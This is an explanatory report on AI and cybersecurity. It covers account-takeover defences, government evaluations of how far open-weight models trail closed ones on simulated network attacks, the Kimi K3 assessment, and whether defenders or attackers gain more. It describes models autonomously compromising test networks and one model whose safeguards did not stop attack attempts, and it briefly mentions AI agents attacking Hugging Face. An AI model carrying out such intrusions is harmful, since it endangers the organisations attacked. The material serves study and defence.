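The remaining advice is to keep tested backups and rehearse how to isolate and restore systems. After the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, many of its online benefit services were still unavailable on the fifth day, according to *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a report by the Turkish state broadcaster TRT Haber. Backups can shorten such an outage, but they don't protect data that has already been stolen.

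### What stops an account takeover

Some of these measures prevent an attacker from logging in, while others only reduce the harm afterwards. For three common attacks, the table compares these measures and the NIST password rules described earlier.

| Measure | Password guessing | Phishing | Stolen session token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long passwords and a blocklist | makes it much harder | no effect | no effect |
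| Limit on failed logins | restricts online guessing only | no effect | no effect |
| One-time code typed by the user | a guessed password is not enough | an imitation site can pass the code on | no effect |
| Passkey, with no password as a fallback | nothing to guess | does not work on an imitation site | no effect |
| Short sessions | no effect | shortens the attacker's access | shortens the attacker's access |
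| Separate, restricted administrator accounts | limits the damage | limits the damage | limits the damage |
| Monitoring and fast response | limits the damage | limits the damage | limits the damage |

NIST's limit of 100 consecutive failed logins still allows targeted guessing. At the success rates in the PassLLM experiments, an attacker with the personal details of 1,000 ordinary users might get into 125 to 316 accounts without exceeding the limit. The real number should be lower where a service follows NIST's other rules, because many of the leaked passwords in these experiments would be too short or on the blocklist. A service can also set a stricter limit, or replace passwords with passkeys, which can't be guessed.

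In April 2026 the NCSC recommended passkeys as the default way for consumers to log in. A service gets the full benefit only if it also removes the weaker alternatives. If users who lose their passkey can get back in with a password or a code sent by text, an attacker can try that route instead.

Token theft is the main gap in passkey protection. The same month, the agency warned that the Russian group APT28 was hijacking vulnerable routers to steal passwords and authentication tokens. A service can limit the damage by ending sessions sooner and asking for the passkey again before a sensitive action, such as changing the recovery address, but a thief may still have time to read the victim's email.

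Requiring passkeys at login also doesn't stop an intruder inside a company network from using "pass the hash", which means logging in with a copied password hash. Restricting where administrators log in makes this harder but doesn't guarantee protection, since the models in Zero Energy reached the administrator's hash despite such a restriction. AISI's result doesn't show how much the restriction slowed the attack.

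### How far behind open-weight models are

Restricting one model can't keep an ability from attackers for long if other developers are close behind. RUSI, a London defence think tank, argued after the release of Claude Mythos that this kind of capability was likely to spread. OpenAI already had a specialised cyber model, and the Chinese company 360 Digital Security Group had reported progress with its own system for finding flaws.

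Open-weight models make the restrictions even less durable. OpenAI can monitor requests to Astra, ban an account or withdraw the model, but the developer of an open-weight model loses that control once people have downloaded it.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. For each open model, AISI looked for closed models with a similar score and counted the months between release dates. It tested the models on 70 of its short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It also ran them ten times on The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

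| Open-weight model | Closest match on short tasks | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6, four months older | similar to Claude Opus 4.5, almost seven months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, five months older | below Claude Sonnet 4.5, seven months older |

AISI's headline estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the network, the DeepSeek model did worse than a closed model that was released seven months earlier and was not among the leaders at hacking, so its lag there must have exceeded seven months. AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer cyber ranges than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

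The short tasks have a different weakness, because only eight of the 70 were at expert level and the best closed models now solve nearly all the easier ones. An open model can therefore catch up on the easier tasks without matching the leaders on harder work. Raising the budget to 50 million tokens and using the full suite did not change which closed models most closely matched the open ones, so the token cap doesn't explain the result. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

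The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full run on The Last Ones cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6. An attacker could buy 71 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs would help if success depended partly on luck, but not if the model got stuck at the same step every time. Refusals rarely interfered with AISI's tests.

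AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the lag has shortened. But the difference in ability hasn't necessarily shrunk, because it also depends on how fast models improve. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, the leader can handle tasks roughly 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as a model four to seven months behind can. If they doubled every three months, the same lag would mean tasks 2.5 to five times as long.

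There is little public evidence on how often criminals use open models. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, published in September 2026, reports that most documented misuse had involved closed models. This may be partly because misuse of closed models is easier to detect. Anthropic could see what the GTG-1002 group asked Claude to do, but nobody has a comparable view of a model running on a criminal's own computer. By November, the NCSC was describing attackers who combined hacking programs with cheap open models.

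### The assessment of Kimi K3

A stronger open model, Kimi K3, appeared within weeks of GLM-5.2. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched it on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI (2026) tested it jointly and published their results on 23 July. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence.

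| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | much higher |
| Browser flaws on which the model ran its own code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones, average step reached | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate from 0.3% to 45%, but it shows that the model can take over a small, weakly defended network when it starts with access. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of attack. The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the table compares only abilities.

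The length of the lag depends on the skill. Mythos Preview first completed The Last Ones in April, only three months before Kimi K3. Kimi K3's average progress was close to that of Opus 4.6, which was about five months older. But Mythos Preview could already use 18 of the 41 browser flaws to run its own code, and Kimi K3 couldn't do so with any of them. The open model would be a fair substitute for an attacker moving through a poorly protected office network, but not for one who needed a browser exploit.

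The assessment was preliminary. The institutes ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3. CAISI based its estimate of the model's overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone, so that estimate is much less certain than its estimates for the other models.

### The forecast for 2027

Haigh forecast that open models will probably have cyber abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. He based this on a lag of four to six months, which he attributed to AISI reporting, but the public figure from July was four to seven months. AISI had listed no newer comparison of open and closed models by 25 November, so he may have used unpublished results or rounded the old ones.

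Adding the lag to the release dates gives a rough timetable:

| Assumed lag | Open match for GPT-6 Astra | Open match for GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 4–6 months | January–March 2027 | March–May 2027 |
| 6–10 months, as in 2025 | March–July 2027 | May–September 2027 |

Even a lag of 13 months would put both dates within 2027. But the forecast assumes that open developers will reproduce the latest advances about as quickly as they reproduced earlier ones, and AISI warned in July that its result does not predict this. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched only closed models from February 2026 or earlier, before the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. Astra's success on Zero Energy was another jump.

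Kimi K3 is the only open model that the UK and US have tested jointly since the April jump. It caught up quickly on a simulated network but not on browser exploits.

"Comparable" is also open to interpretation. An open model might match Astra's average on short tasks and still fail on a network without a planted route. DeepSeek V4-Pro was further behind on the network than on short tasks, and a future open model could be too. A defender planning for 2027 should treat the forecast as a reasonable assumption, because passkeys and faster patching are worthwhile even if the forecast proves a year too early.

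### Whether defenders or attackers gain more

A model that finds a weakness can help the owner fix it or an intruder exploit it. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) found nine arguments in the literature that AI favors attackers and nine that it favors defenders. Some of the best evidence since then comes from AISI's two-week exercise on its own research platform.

AISI's staff used a test copy of the platform, which runs on Amazon's cloud. The copy contained no real data. They assumed that an attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access to one machine and wanted other researchers' data or credentials. In one approach, a model reviewed the source code. In another, an agent attacked the running system without help. In a third, a security researcher worked alongside the model and approved each action.

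Both approaches that attacked the running system found a misconfiguration that AISI had not known about. An ordinary user could combine five steps to reach other people's work and data without any action by the victims. One model found this path for less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000. AISI's engineers, who have since fixed the misconfiguration, thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

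The source-code review was the easiest to set up and produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many were exaggerated or impossible to exploit. Experienced engineers had to sort through them, so this approach took the most human time, and the token bill understates the exercise's cost. The exercise also shows a disadvantage for defenders, who have to examine every plausible report, while an attacker who finds one working path can ignore the false ones.

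AISI nevertheless had advantages an outsider would lack. It had the source code and a safe copy to attack, it could fail as often as it liked, and it could close the attack path permanently. An intruder with the same model and a researcher's login might have found the same path for £150, but only if AISI had not looked first. Every model AISI tried found something worth fixing, so a defender can benefit without the most restricted model.

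Other defenders report similar gains. The NCSC's Paul Chichester said models were finding flaws in government systems that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to uncover, according to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* presents work with the NCSC on using AI to harden systems and detect threats better. Open-weight models can help too. Hugging Face used them when it fought off OpenAI's agents in July, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

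Defenders may also need open models because they can lose access to closed ones. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the US government ordered Anthropic in June to obtain licences before offering its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. A hospital that relied on one of them to check its systems would have lost it without warning. Nobody can withdraw an open model from its users in this way, whether they are defenders or criminals.

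The strongest argument for an attacker's advantage is that defenders still have to repair a flaw after finding it. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that the immediate problem may be that AI finds flaws faster than organisations can fix them, and the slow patching in the Verizon data supports this. An attacker needs only one forgotten machine, and cheap models make it easier to search for one.

The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. This is evidence that attackers are using AI more, but not that they are gaining an advantage over defenders. Publicity may have encouraged victims to report attacks, and the figures may omit attacks that defenders' AI prevented.

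Woodward and Rogoyski also argued in August that AI does not yet let attackers into organisations with sound basic security. Zero Energy is evidence against this, but the router error and the missing protections make it inconclusive.

Much of the disagreement is about timing. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, expects more pressure on organisations now but thinks the long-term effect could be positive if technology suppliers use AI to find flaws, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats*. If a supplier removes a flaw before selling a product, no customer has to install a fix. But old products will remain in use for years, so attackers could benefit well before most customers do.

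The gains will also be uneven. Just Security, a US law and policy site, says criminals have long targeted small businesses, local hospitals and schools because they can't afford the best defences. Security companies say AI has cut the time they need to investigate an incident from hours to minutes, but this helps only the organisations that hire them. Small organisations can still defend against password guessing without AI of their own. If a school moves its staff to passkeys and removes the password login, attackers gain nothing there by guessing passwords better. The school has no equally simple remedy for flaws in the software it uses, and depends on its suppliers to find and fix them before attackers find them.
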